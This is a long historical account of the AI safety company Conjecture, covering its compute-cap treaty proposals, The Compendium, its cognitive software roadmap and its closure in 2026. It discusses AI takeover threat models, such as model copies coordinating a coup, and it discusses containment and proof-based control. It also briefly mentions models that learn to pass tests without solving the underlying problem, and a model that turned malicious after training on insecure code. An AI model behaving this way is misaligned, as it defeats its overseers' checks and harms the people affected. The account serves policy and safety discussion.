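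That commenter also worried about groupthink, because most of the staff reportedly expected AGI within seven years and put the chance of it ending in disaster above 60 percent. Another reader compared this to Greenpeace employees having strong views about the environment. Like-minded people do apply to such places, which explains the agreement, but they may not notice if their shared view is wrong.

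At one point the post had a net score of 154 from 136 votes on the EA Forum, but only 24 from 105 votes on LessWrong. Some commenters suggested that Conjecture's short timelines and high estimates of risk were closer to LessWrong's culture, and that criticism of the company therefore felt like criticism of the site's users.

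## Campaigning against the AI race, 2023 to 2024

Cognitive emulation could compete only if governments held back faster ways of building AI. In 2023 Conjecture's leaders began to call for this, first in blog posts and open letters and then in a draft treaty. By late 2024 they were asking ordinary readers to oppose the AI race.

### "AGI in sight"

The campaign began with Conjecture's *AGI in sight* on 18 February 2023, a week before the cognitive emulation announcement. The company thought there was a significant chance of AGI within five years, and could think of no obstacle that would last more than six months once people worked seriously on it. Meanwhile, nobody knew how to make language models truthful, explain their decisions or predict what a larger one could do.

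Most of this was familiar to people in AI safety, but the post also criticised other AI organisations. Conjecture listed eight reasons people had given it for not slowing down. One was that it would be better for their own organisation to build AGI than for a less careful one to. Every company can say this about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none slows down. Conjecture urged readers to ask people at AI companies whether they thought racing was right and what their alignment plan was, and to pass on the answers.

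Conjecture did not name the people it was criticising, because they had spoken in confidence and it expected to suffer for attacking competitors. It told readers that things were worse than the post described.

Conjecture also asked readers who saw remaining obstacles to AGI to say so without describing them, in case the description helped someone build it. Several commenters on *AGI in sight* said they saw obstacles. One, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, agreed that time was short but knew of at least one problem that nobody seemed close to solving. Another had a median forecast of eight or nine years, and a third guessed twenty. AI progress since then has been closer to Conjecture's expectations than to the twenty-year guess.

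The claim that AI was already superhuman at "just about any task" with a benchmark was false in February 2023, and readers were right to object to it. Asking people not to describe obstacles made things worse, because nobody could then weigh them up. One commenter asked how anyone could slow AI down, since developers could escape one country's rules by moving to another. Conjecture spent much of the year working on an answer.

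### The letter and the statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Leahy signed it, as did the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

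In May, Leahy also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, though they had not signed the letter. The statement didn't commit them to any action, so they could keep training larger models. Much of Conjecture's later campaigning was about AI companies admitting the danger without agreeing to stop.

### Limits on training compute

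In July Conjecture sent its first detailed proposals to the British government's new taskforce, led by Ian Hogarth, a Conjecture investor. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) recommended that companies register large training runs in advance. Runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would need audits and close monitoring, and runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Conjecture wanted officials to test models during training and stop the run if a model failed, because a company could use a finished model internally, or thieves could steal it, even if the government banned its sale.

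Andrea Miotti, who worked on policy at Conjecture, then gave the limits numbers. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic sums, that the computers carry out. A rough rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, therefore took about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed a legally binding moratorium on systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would forbid anyone, including their own armed forces, to develop, possess or use one. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty would not restrict systems below 10²¹ FLOP, except that it would ban AGI and superintelligence regardless of the computing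 power they needed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's "danger threshold" |
| 5 × 10²² | GPT-NeoX-20B |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti's "moratorium threshold" |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the European Union's AI Act |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, by outside estimates |
| 10²⁶ | "Controlled models" in the American AI Diffusion Framework |

The treaty would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale, as well as its successors. GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI had released for free a year and a half earlier, was nearly 50 times over the lower limit.

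Each government would enforce the treaty in its own territory. It would report the locations of large numbers of advanced chips, accept checks on how their owners used them, and negotiate over access for independent inspectors. It would also report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build such systems, can both veto the Council's decisions. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) suggested using sanctions and limits on chip exports to put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty.

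He also wanted governments to have an emergency "kill switch", meaning they could contact a developer or cloud company and quickly have it stop a training run or withdraw a model. Officials would practise this every few months, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use compute limits to identify models for closer examination, then choose any restrictions based on the results. The European and American limits in the table work roughly this way, since they trigger requirements rather than a ban. They will apply to a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

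A cap must also fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, governments would have to halve the cap every year to keep the same systems out of reach, and after ten years it would be about 10²¹ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so one chip could reach that limit in 29 days. Inspectors can't realistically watch everyone who owns a single chip, even though they can find a warehouse with thousands.

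Miotti expected the limits to fall and planned yearly meetings in Geneva to revise them. But his danger threshold started at 10²¹ FLOP, low enough that a university group with one good chip could have come under the rules in 2023. *Taking control* goes further than the treaty and requires developers above the danger threshold to provide positive evidence of safety before they begin. Miotti acknowledged that experts didn't know how to produce such evidence, so in practice the rules for the middle band might have been closer to a second ban.

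The drafting was also careless in places. Miotti wrote that AGI might appear outside the authorised project if the cap was too low, when he evidently meant too high. The treaty counts only 32-bit operations, although companies do most of their training in 16-bit arithmetic, so read literally it would miss most training. Lawyers could easily fix such mistakes, but no government took the draft to that stage. It remained part of the academic discussion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the draft among earlier proposals and credits Akash Wasil as its co-author, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also cites it.

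### One laboratory for the whole world

A cap would delay AGI but not make it safe. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed using the delay for research in a single international laboratory, the only one legally allowed to train models above the cap. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory.

MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. It would move on to slightly stronger systems only if it succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues gave cognitive emulation as one example of a safer design. They acknowledged that such designs could not compete with opaque models trained on more computing power, a problem MAGIC would solve by removing the competition.

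Member governments would enforce the monopoly by requiring cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The governments would also check on one another, keep a register of advanced chips, and stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join.

The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral place such as Singapore. Staff would know only about their own part of the work, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. These secrecy rules were in effect Conjecture's infohazard policy backed by state powers, and the reason for them was much the same. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller opaque model, someone could apply the method to a very large one.

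Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that one closed institution might make slower progress than many independent groups, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They promised every member a share of the scientific and economic benefits, but wanted to restrict who could take part in the most sensitive research. A country might therefore have to shut down its own companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models and rely on a laboratory its scientists couldn't enter. If MAGIC succeeded, the governments or officials who controlled it could also become extraordinarily powerful. The proposal depends on trust between members, which is scarce in a race, and Hausenloy and colleagues chose not to address whether it was politically feasible.

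### The case against company-written scaling policies

AI companies had a different plan. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for deciding when a model needed stronger safeguards. ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, recommended such policies to the whole industry. Under such a policy, a company might test whether each new model could help make biological weapons. If the model's ability passed a certain level, the company would have to improve its security and safeguards before going further.

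Each company enforces its own policy, and Miotti thought this alone made the policies inadequate. The company chooses the tests, decides how much risk is acceptable and can change its mind. The policies even allowed a company to break its own rules if it believed a reckless competitor was creating a greater danger, and in a race every company can find such a competitor.

Miotti also thought the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They let a company carry on until tests showed that a model was dangerous, whereas the builder of a nuclear power station has to show that the station is safe. The tests could miss abilities nobody had thought to look for. If a test did reveal a model that might escape human control, no one yet knew what safeguard would be enough, and Anthropic had not worked out what its most advanced category of models would require.

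These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary policies alone. But the policies' supporters saw them as a start, because companies could adopt them immediately and regulators could later make them compulsory. Miotti's comparison with nuclear power supports a strict regulator as much as a ban. His stronger argument was that until someone knows how to show that a model is safe, a strict regulator would have to refuse permission anyway.

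### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

On 24 October 2023 Leahy and Alfour accused some supporters of scaling policies of lying, saying that they privately wanted a complete halt. According to Leahy and Alfour, a typical person in AI safety reasoned that stopping AGI would be best but was politically impossible, and that anyone who asked for it would look like an extremist, so it was better to ask for something modest and keep quiet about the rest.

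Leahy and Alfour counted this as lying because it predictably leaves people with a false belief, even if every sentence is true. They also thought it was a bad strategy. Officials and investors had told them many times that they were a minority and that most people in AI safety saw an acceptable way to keep building stronger models. AI companies then used the same argument against them.

Leahy and Alfour told people who felt trapped by the "Overton window", the range of opinions that count as respectable, "YOU ARE the Overton window." Their point was that speaking out can lead others to do the same. Suppose ten advisers all want a halt, but each will say so only after two others have. If nobody goes first, an official hears ten requests for milder rules and concludes that the experts see no need to stop, but if two speak out anyway, the other eight follow.

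They wanted influential organisations such as the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy to say publicly that all AGI progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying. They accepted that people who spoke out would lose influence at first. They singled out Paul Christiano, whose organisation had promoted scaling policies, for "the loudest silence".

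Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. The post drew 74 comments on LessWrong but a net score of only 14.

Many of the replies to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* concerned what its targets really believed. One commenter thought many of them expected good regulation to bring the risk below 10 percent without an immediate halt. The commenter gave some admittedly rough figures of their own for the chance of doom:

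- 35 percent by default
- 25 percent if an American executive order paused scaling in 2024
- 5 percent with a good regulator enforcing something like scaling policies
- 3 percent with a worldwide pause of ten years or more

Someone who thinks a worldwide pause would be only slightly safer than a regulator, and far harder to get, could honestly campaign for the regulator. The commenter said that if they ran the United States, they would slow scaling considerably but focus on safety standards, because strong international cooperation was lacking. Another reader replied that whoever ran the United States would be very well placed to organise that cooperation.

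A reader on the EA Forum objected to the word "lying", arguing that someone who prefers a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they conceal the preference for $20. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, complained about people who replied that lies of omission aren't lies, including one who argued that witnesses in court have to swear to tell "the whole truth" precisely because leaving things out isn't lying. But the EA Forum reader was making a different point, that asking for a second choice doesn't in itself hide anything.

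The most detailed reply came from a commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. In the commenter's experience, many of these people worried most about AI taking over but talked to officials about biological weapons, because officials took that danger more seriously. The commenter didn't consider this lying, but found it troubling that advisers who expected superintelligence within a few years were not telling the people who could act on the warning. Newcomers also faced social pressure, because established advisers feared that an amateur would make a bad impression on a congressional aide, who would then dismiss the same idea when someone better prepared brought it up.

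The commenter drew the line at a direct question, and another reader offered a test case. At a Senate hearing, Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered that he didn't know, then recommended outside testing and better tracking of computing power. The reader believed Matheny was much more worried than this suggested. Others thought it was a stretch to call his answer a lie, since nobody knows.

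One commenter said they would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think everyone needed to announce such a view. They compared a general pause to calls for economic "degrowth". Scientists had helped by saying climate change was real, but the commenter thought pressure on them to endorse degrowth had damaged the cause.

Leahy and Alfour had a strong case that officials need to know what their advisers believe, even when it is inconvenient. Their evidence that many people secretly agreed with them was much weaker, because it came from private conversations that nobody else could check. Their definition of lying also creates problems for Conjecture, which had advised staff to avoid implying that secret projects existed. In *AGI in sight*, Conjecture had acted more consistently with the later essay by withholding names but telling readers it was doing so.

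### The Bletchley Park summit and ControlAI

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited Conjecture as well as the large AI companies. In *Taking control*, Miotti had said he would consider the summit excellent if participants agreed to limit scaling and end the race to AGI, adequate if they recognised the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to act, and insufficient if companies were left to govern themselves.

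The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on researching the risks but set no limit on training. This fell short of what Miotti had called "adequate", though getting the American and Chinese governments to sign the same warning was an achievement. Miotti had hoped that a second summit six months later would consider his treaty. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks very similar to the scaling policies he opposed.

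By the time of the Bletchley summit, Miotti was leading his own campaign group, ControlAI, which argued for binding limits on AI companies. Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded or advised it. Conjecture and ControlAI were close at first, and Miotti listed both as his affiliations in *Taking control*. They also made much the same arguments. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* describes modern AI as something companies grow from data without needing to understand it, with progress limited more by chips, electricity and data than by scientific insight.

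ControlAI could appeal directly to the public, so it suited a political campaign better than a software company's research blog did. It commissioned a YouGov poll of British voters, in which 78 percent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74 percent thought the government should prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. Miotti cited these results alongside an American poll in which 82 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The polls are decent evidence that people were uneasy about AI, but weaker evidence that they supported Miotti's cap, because it is easy for people to favour a limit when no one mentions that it would take away a product they use.

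### The Compendium

In late 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell put their whole case into one long document for readers who knew nothing about AI. The argument of Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, goes roughly like this:

1. The companies building AGI believe that whoever gets there first will gain extreme power, so none of them wants to slow down. Large technology firms already back them, and governments will follow.
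2. More money, chips and data reliably produce more capable AI, and no one has a theory of intelligence that says where this will stop.
3. An AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. It will improve itself into a superintelligence.
4. People won't be able to control something so much more powerful than they are. It may reshape the world in ways that kill them without any malice, as people have driven other species to extinction.
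5. Preventing this would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and perhaps trillions of dollars. There is probably not enough time, and companies in the race have co-opted many of the existing safety and regulatory efforts.
6. People must therefore oppose the race and build global institutions that can manage the technology.

The third step depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop the next, and each new generation works twice as fast. Later generations then take 6 months, 3 months and so on to develop, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many there are. But if each generation also takes twice as much work to develop as the one before, each takes 12 months and progress never accelerates. Evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't by itself show which case is closer to the truth.

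Critics focused on the fourth step. One reader disputed that the powerful always control the weak, since generals could overthrow most civilian governments but usually don't. Another answered that a coup requires many people to cooperate, and a general's subordinates would report the plot. A third reader pointed out that this also counted against an AI takeover, because a billion copies of a model would have to coordinate. The reply was that copies of the same model would probably share its values and could all receive the same retraining at once, which is impossible for an army. This makes an AI coup easier to organise than a human one, provided that the copies have that goal.

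The same critic thought *The Compendium* relied on an outdated picture of AI as a machine that pursues one badly chosen goal at any cost. In the critic's view, modern models behaved much more like people and understood the intention behind an instruction. Leahy and his co-authors had argued that a system's power and autonomy made it dangerous, whatever its intentions. But that argument still requires some reason to expect the system's aims to differ from ours, and several readers thought this part needed far more detail. The authors agreed to work on it.

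Their chess analogy also overstated the grandmaster's advantage. They gave an average player rated 1200 one chance in a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, but the standard rating formula gives that player an expected score of about 1 in 1,800. It reaches one in a million only against the best chess programs, rated around 3600. The critic made the more basic objection that even a superintelligence might not win as reliably in the real world as in chess, because chess is perfectly predictable, while small measurement errors can ruin real-world forecasts.

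Another reader found that the document had understated a large data centre's electricity use by a factor of about 120. It gave the equivalent of 1,000 American households, but a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws as much power as about 121,000 households. The authors promised to check the figures. Someone else suggested acknowledging early how strange the idea of extinction would sound to most people. One author replied that they would consider this for later versions, but thought such hedging could make them sound uncertain and defensive. Leahy then took the argument to a wider audience in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released on 22 November.

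Even sympathetic readers were disappointed by the advice on what to do. One wrote that after describing the most important problem in the world, the document mostly told people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. This reader thought an experienced researcher who was ready to change careers would want something more ambitious, such as helping officials understand the risk. One of the authors replied that they had cut a section on how small civic actions could add up to preventing extinction, because they couldn't get it right before the deadline. A harsher critic said that fewer than a dozen people came to protests by the campaign group PauseAI, and that the authors had no political means of getting what they wanted. ControlAI later tried to gain political influence by lobbying lawmakers directly.

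## Cognitive software and the end of the company, December 2024 to March 2026

*The Compendium* told people to oppose the AI race but said little about what engineers should build instead. Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out Conjecture's answer in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, published on 2 December 2024. Cognitive emulation was still the goal. The company had kept the technical details private in 2023, but it would now pursue that goal through programming tools that anyone could try.

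### Why they expected AI software to become unmanageable

Leahy and Alfour took their main example from a Hacker News post by a former employee of the software company Oracle. According to the post, nobody understands the millions of lines of code behind Oracle's database, whose behaviour depends on thousands of interacting settings. A programmer who changes one line has to run millions of tests, which takes days, then sort out the thousands that fail and wait months for approval.

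This is so hard because the settings interact. Twenty on/off settings have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If each setting affected only its own part of the program, 40 tests would be enough.

Leahy and Alfour thought neural networks were worse. Oracle's programmers can at least test one piece of code at a time, but nobody knows how to divide a network into pieces and test each one. Developers instead evaluate the whole model, and a change that improves one result often worsens another.

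In most engineering, people can't get far beyond what they understand. A program that nobody understands eventually becomes too hard to extend. Leahy and Alfour called this "software senescence", and it at least stops the program from growing. AI has no such limit, because a company can make a model more capable by adding data and chips without understanding it any better. They compared the result to cancer. Coding assistants were already producing dubious code, and developers were putting models inside other software, which made that software harder to predict.

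They also worried that AI could make it harder to assign responsibility. If a programmer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority 10 percent less visible, a court could find the line, its author and the managers who approved it. A trained recommendation model might have the same effect without containing any such line, and the company could blame the algorithm.

The Oracle story supports only part of this argument. Oracle's database has been among the most widely used in the world for decades, so software that nobody fully understands can still succeed if its owner pays for enough tests. The argument is stronger on security, because an attacker needs only one fault that nobody thought to test for.

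### The five phases

Leahy and Alfour used "cognitive program" to mean instructions that you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern but could not write in ordinary code, such as "Read these complaints and put the urgent ones first." Cognitive software combines such instructions with ordinary code, and they wanted engineers to design, test and maintain it like any other software. Their plan had five phases, which they expected to overlap.

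| Phase | What it was meant to provide | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Hosting, databases and access to language models | Tactics, a platform open to outside users |
| 2. Language design | A programming language built around language models | CTAC, an early version available on Tactics |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Many simple components that still work together | In-house debugging tools, not ready for release |
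| 4. Vertical scaling | Models that engineers teach one piece at a time | Internal research |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Programs that solve problems as people do | Some research, no product |

The first phase came out of the company's own frustrations. Its researchers had lost more time to servers, logins and database connections than to problems with AI. Tactics took care of these. A user wrote a small program, called a tactic, and the platform immediately made it available for other software to call. A tactic could be a single line:

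`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

This sends the request to a language model and stores the reply under a name, so the next line of code can use it. Users could switch between model providers, so Conjecture didn't have to train a competitive model itself. But every tactic relied on the kind of opaque network that the plan was supposed to move away from.

CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics, was about halfway between a programming language and a way of writing prompts. Leahy and Alfour thought people in AI safety had overlooked language design, a field that had spent decades on how to tell a computer what you want and get it. They took ideas from Ltac, the language for writing proof steps in Coq (now Rocq), a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and, if it fails, leaves the proof as it was. Leahy and Alfour wrongly wrote that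 it then tries again, but they were right that undoing a failed step is hard to do in most languages.

Suppose a tactic reads a customer's email, marks an order as refunded and drafts a reply, and a check then finds that it picked the wrong order. A command like "try" could automatically restore the order's old status, but it couldn't take back a reply the system had already sent. This problem doesn't arise with a proof, which exists entirely inside the computer, but much of the work people want from AI has effects outside it.

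Other planned commands would have a program pause for a person when its recent steps looked wrong, review its own record, or turn a successful series of steps into a new tactic. Because Conjecture controlled the language, it could add these directly. But a new language starts with few users, few libraries and hardly any examples for a coding model to learn from.

Horizontal scaling meant getting a system to do more kinds of task without making any of them harder. The template was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft. GPT-4 controls the game only through short JavaScript programs it writes, called skills, and later skills can use earlier ones. The system therefore stores what it learns in files that people can read, and people could write some of these files themselves.

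Leahy and Alfour looked through these files and found sensible skills, such as one for mining coal, followed by clutter like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one skill that takes the type of ore and the amount as inputs. With five ores and ten possible amounts, that leaves one file to check instead of 50.

A system like Voyager with control of an ordinary computer could learn almost anything. To keep it within limits, people would read its code before it ran, watch it running and stop it if necessary, and study the record afterwards. Leahy and Alfour also wanted to revive old measures of how complicated a program is. One of these, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decisions in a simple program plus one. The tactic about the mammal contains no decisions, so it scores 1, even though nobody can list everything the model might reply. The measure therefore misses most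 of what makes cognitive software complicated. They said it needed improving but did not say how.

Some abilities, such as writing in a particular style or doing a task too urgent for a long chain of steps, don't fit into small programs. For these, engineers have to change the model itself. In the fourth phase they would use "deliberate teaching", adding one piece of knowledge, checking how the model had absorbed it and what else had changed, and undoing the step if they didn't like the result. If a shop taught its model that refunds take 14 days, for example, its engineers would check that the model answered differently worded questions correctly and that it hadn't started giving 14 days as the delivery time.

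Nobody knows everything an existing model has learned. Leahy and Alfour therefore imagined an "Empty Language Model", which would learn patterns first and then facts. Engineers would add only the facts that a job required and track what the model concluded from each. I doubt that patterns and facts can be separated so neatly, since a model that has learned how people explain their actions must also have learned a good deal about people.

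Leahy and Alfour said that a true Empty Language Model was too expensive for Conjecture to pursue, so the company never tested the idea. One reader suspected that the real obstacle was theoretical. Leahy replied that he couldn't afford the computers or the staff even to begin. The reader still thought a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make progress, and suggested offering a prize.

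The company worked instead on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. It wanted to predict what a model would conclude from a set of facts, and to prevent it from learning other things by accident, such as human psychology from programmers' comments in code. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but gave no results. The problem was real, since training on insecure code, for example, has made a model malicious in other ways too.

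Cognitive emulation itself came last. Leahy and Alfour wanted to collect experts' tricks, such as the standard ways mathematicians attack a difficult proof, and describe them well enough for programs to reuse. Mathematicians mostly pass these tricks on by talking to one another. The experts would teach the system by working with it, and come to understand their own subject better. This plan gives a clearer idea of what might have gone into the "AI macros" of July 2023, but it still doesn't explain how anyone would work out what the assembled system could not do.

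### How confident Leahy was

Leahy told a reader that he was most confident in the first three phases, which are mostly good software engineering. The reader objected that the plan left the hard part until last. A company can spend years making modest systems readable without learning anything about a system clever enough to modify itself. It may also find that making a system more capable makes it less readable.

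Leahy hoped cognitive emulation would let people avoid the usual alignment problems rather than solve them. If engineers couldn't predict what a design would do, they could choose not to build it and try another. More speculatively, he thought some of the problems would disappear with better understanding. He suggested that someone who could build an animal cell by cell wouldn't need psychology to predict its behaviour, and that engineers who understood an AI that well might not need to talk about its "goals". The reader disagreed that people talk about goals only out of ignorance.

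Careful companies would do well not to build unpredictable systems, but their restraint does not stop careless companies from building them. Leahy accepted this and called it a political problem. The reader thought it was a bad problem to leave to politics, because the line between readable and unreadable systems is blurred and companies can make a lot of money by ignoring it.

Another reader worried that Conjecture would still be perfecting its design when someone else built AGI, and would draw talented people away from getting ordinary models to follow instructions safely. Leahy answered that cognitive emulation was a plan for staying below AGI, not for building it. He regarded it as a compromise, the minimum that would allow science to work, and said that with unlimited money and 200 years he would do something very different. He did not expect humanity to make it, but thought it was worth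 trying.

The harshest comment accused the company of losing sight of human extinction and ranting about AI art and coding assistants. Leahy pointed out that he had helped publish a treatise on extinction only weeks before. He thought the roadmap addressed the cause of the same danger, because only the political problem would remain if a superintelligence were simple enough for people to understand completely. The roadmap does give more space to fake pictures of baby peacocks than to extinction, but the comment was unfair to Conjecture's other work.

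### A grant from ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds unusually ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to give mathematical guarantees that an AI system would do a particular job safely. Conjecture's ARIA project, "Cognitive Emulation: Our Path to Safeguarded AI", dates to about April 2025, according to a third-party list of grants. ARIA opened a competition for the machine-learning part of the programme that month, and the project was most likely an entry.

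The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1 million. One or two people from each team would spend three and a half months on a detailed plan, and the team could then compete for a single award of £18 million, about six times the cash Conjecture had at the end of 2024. Only a non-profit could receive the larger award, so Conjecture would have had to create one. Applicants also had to show how they would govern the non-profit, keep it secure and decide what was safe to publish.

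ARIA wanted the winner to develop four things. For an electricity grid, for example, AI assistants would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety rule, such as a limit on the chance of overloading a cable. Other software would reason reliably from that model, check whether a proposed action obeyed the rule, and train a controller to run the grid. If an action failed the check, the system would switch to a more cautious backup controller.

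ARIA was willing to use a powerful AI that nobody understood, provided that it stayed in a secure "box" and supplied a proof that other software could check. With cognitive emulation, Conjecture instead wanted people to be able to follow the AI's reasoning. A proof gives better protection when someone can state the danger precisely, as with an overloaded cable, but readable reasoning would help more in open-ended research, where people usually can't state it that precisely.

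ARIA's spending record, *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), lists a payment of £25,594 to Conjecture Ltd on 15 September 2025 for an unnamed research project. The whole grant was probably larger. Five equal shares of £1 million would be £200,000 each, and in July another small company, Recursive Safeguarding, won a three-month grant of £106,750 from the programme. Conjecture's cash had fallen by about £13,000 a day in 2024, and at that rate even £200,000 would have lasted only about 15 days.

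ARIA cancelled the selection for the £18 million close to the application deadline and moved the money elsewhere in the programme. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had come to think that he would probably choose no team. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the abilities he needed without a special research effort. The cancellation ended the competition for every applicant, so it wasn't a judgement on Conjecture's plan.

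### The announcement of March 2026

In March 2026, four years after the company's founding, Leahy published "Conjecture: A Retrospective" on his own website and announced that the project was ending. He joined ControlAI. The announcement came a few months after ARIA's change of plan, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

Under British law, a company exists until the registrar strikes it off or someone completes a formal winding-up, even after a project ends. Endole's copy of the register still listed Leahy as a director in early 2026.

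### Readable software and general-purpose agents

Leahy and Alfour had expected ordinary AI to keep improving very quickly, but they doubted that anyone could make it reliable without understanding it. By 2026 general-purpose models were working as agents that wrote code, ran it and corrected their mistakes, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2025, Dalrymple had already told ARIA that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had shown the same thing.

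Other companies built these models without anything like an Empty Language Model, and without being able to explain most of what happens inside their networks. If Conjecture thought that poor understanding would soon stop such systems from being useful, it was wrong. It also hoped that customers would accept a less capable system because they could read its work, but that looks much less likely when competing systems can do a day's work alone.

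There may still have been a market for short tasks that have to be right nearly every time. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing an eight-hour task and is equally likely to go wrong at any moment. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/8)

This is about 92 percent for a one-hour task, and the task has to be shorter than seven minutes to reach 99 percent. Conjecture had promised businesses perfect accuracy on small steps, so it was trying to fix a real weakness. But an agent can also use ordinary code and tests to catch its errors, and a customer can add such checks without adopting a new design.

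Agents also resemble Voyager in one respect, because they do much of their work by writing programs that people could in principle read. But according to the main web page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, agents now produce software far faster than human engineers can, and people's ability to verify it hasn't kept up. If a careful reviewer can check 2,000 lines a day and a company's agents write 200,000 a day, the company needs 100 reviewers or has to trust code that nobody has read. This is very close to what Leahy and Alfour had warned about.

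ARIA's new approach is to have the agents write proofs as well. In 2026 it put £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A proof covers every pair, and a small, trusted program can check it. Proofs are also harder to cheat than tests, which a model can learn to pass without solving the underlying problem. Leahy and Alfour also admired this tradition of proof and borrowed from it for CTAC. ARIA's version has the advantage of working on code from any agent, however opaque, but it protects only against dangers that someone has written into the specification.

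None of this shows whether cognitive emulation would have been safer. Testing that would have required building a fairly general system, listing in advance the tasks it couldn't do, and inviting outsiders to prove the list wrong. Conjecture released a platform and an early programming language, which fell far short of that. Even if outsiders had tried 150 randomly chosen tasks from such a list and failed to get the system to do any of them, it might still have been capable of up to 2 percent of the list, at 95 percent confidence. A convincing bound on its abilities would therefore have needed an argument from its design, and neither the 2023 proposal nor the roadmap contained one.

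The agents' success doesn't show that they are safe, either, because a model can do a day's work well and still have dangerous abilities its maker hasn't discovered. This was Leahy's original complaint about GPT-3. ARIA began its programme with the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but later wrote that events had disproved it. Conjecture's design needed much stronger restraint, enforced by law, which no government had imposed by March 2026.

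## ControlAI and the campaign to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 to December 2026

When Leahy joined ControlAI in March 2026, its staff had been contacting British legislators for more than a year. The group had earlier run three short campaigns, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 its only aim has been an international ban on developing superintelligence, and it deliberately does not campaign on other AI issues.

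### Briefing legislators one at a time

*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, compared ControlAI's method to the way companies manage sales. A staff member contacts a legislator, usually a stranger, and asks for a meeting. At the meeting, the staff member explains what artificial superintelligence (ASI) is, why experts think it could kill everyone, and how countries could agree not to build it, then asks the legislator to support a public statement. Later, the staff member asks for more, such as a speech or article about the danger, then a debate, an amendment or a bill.

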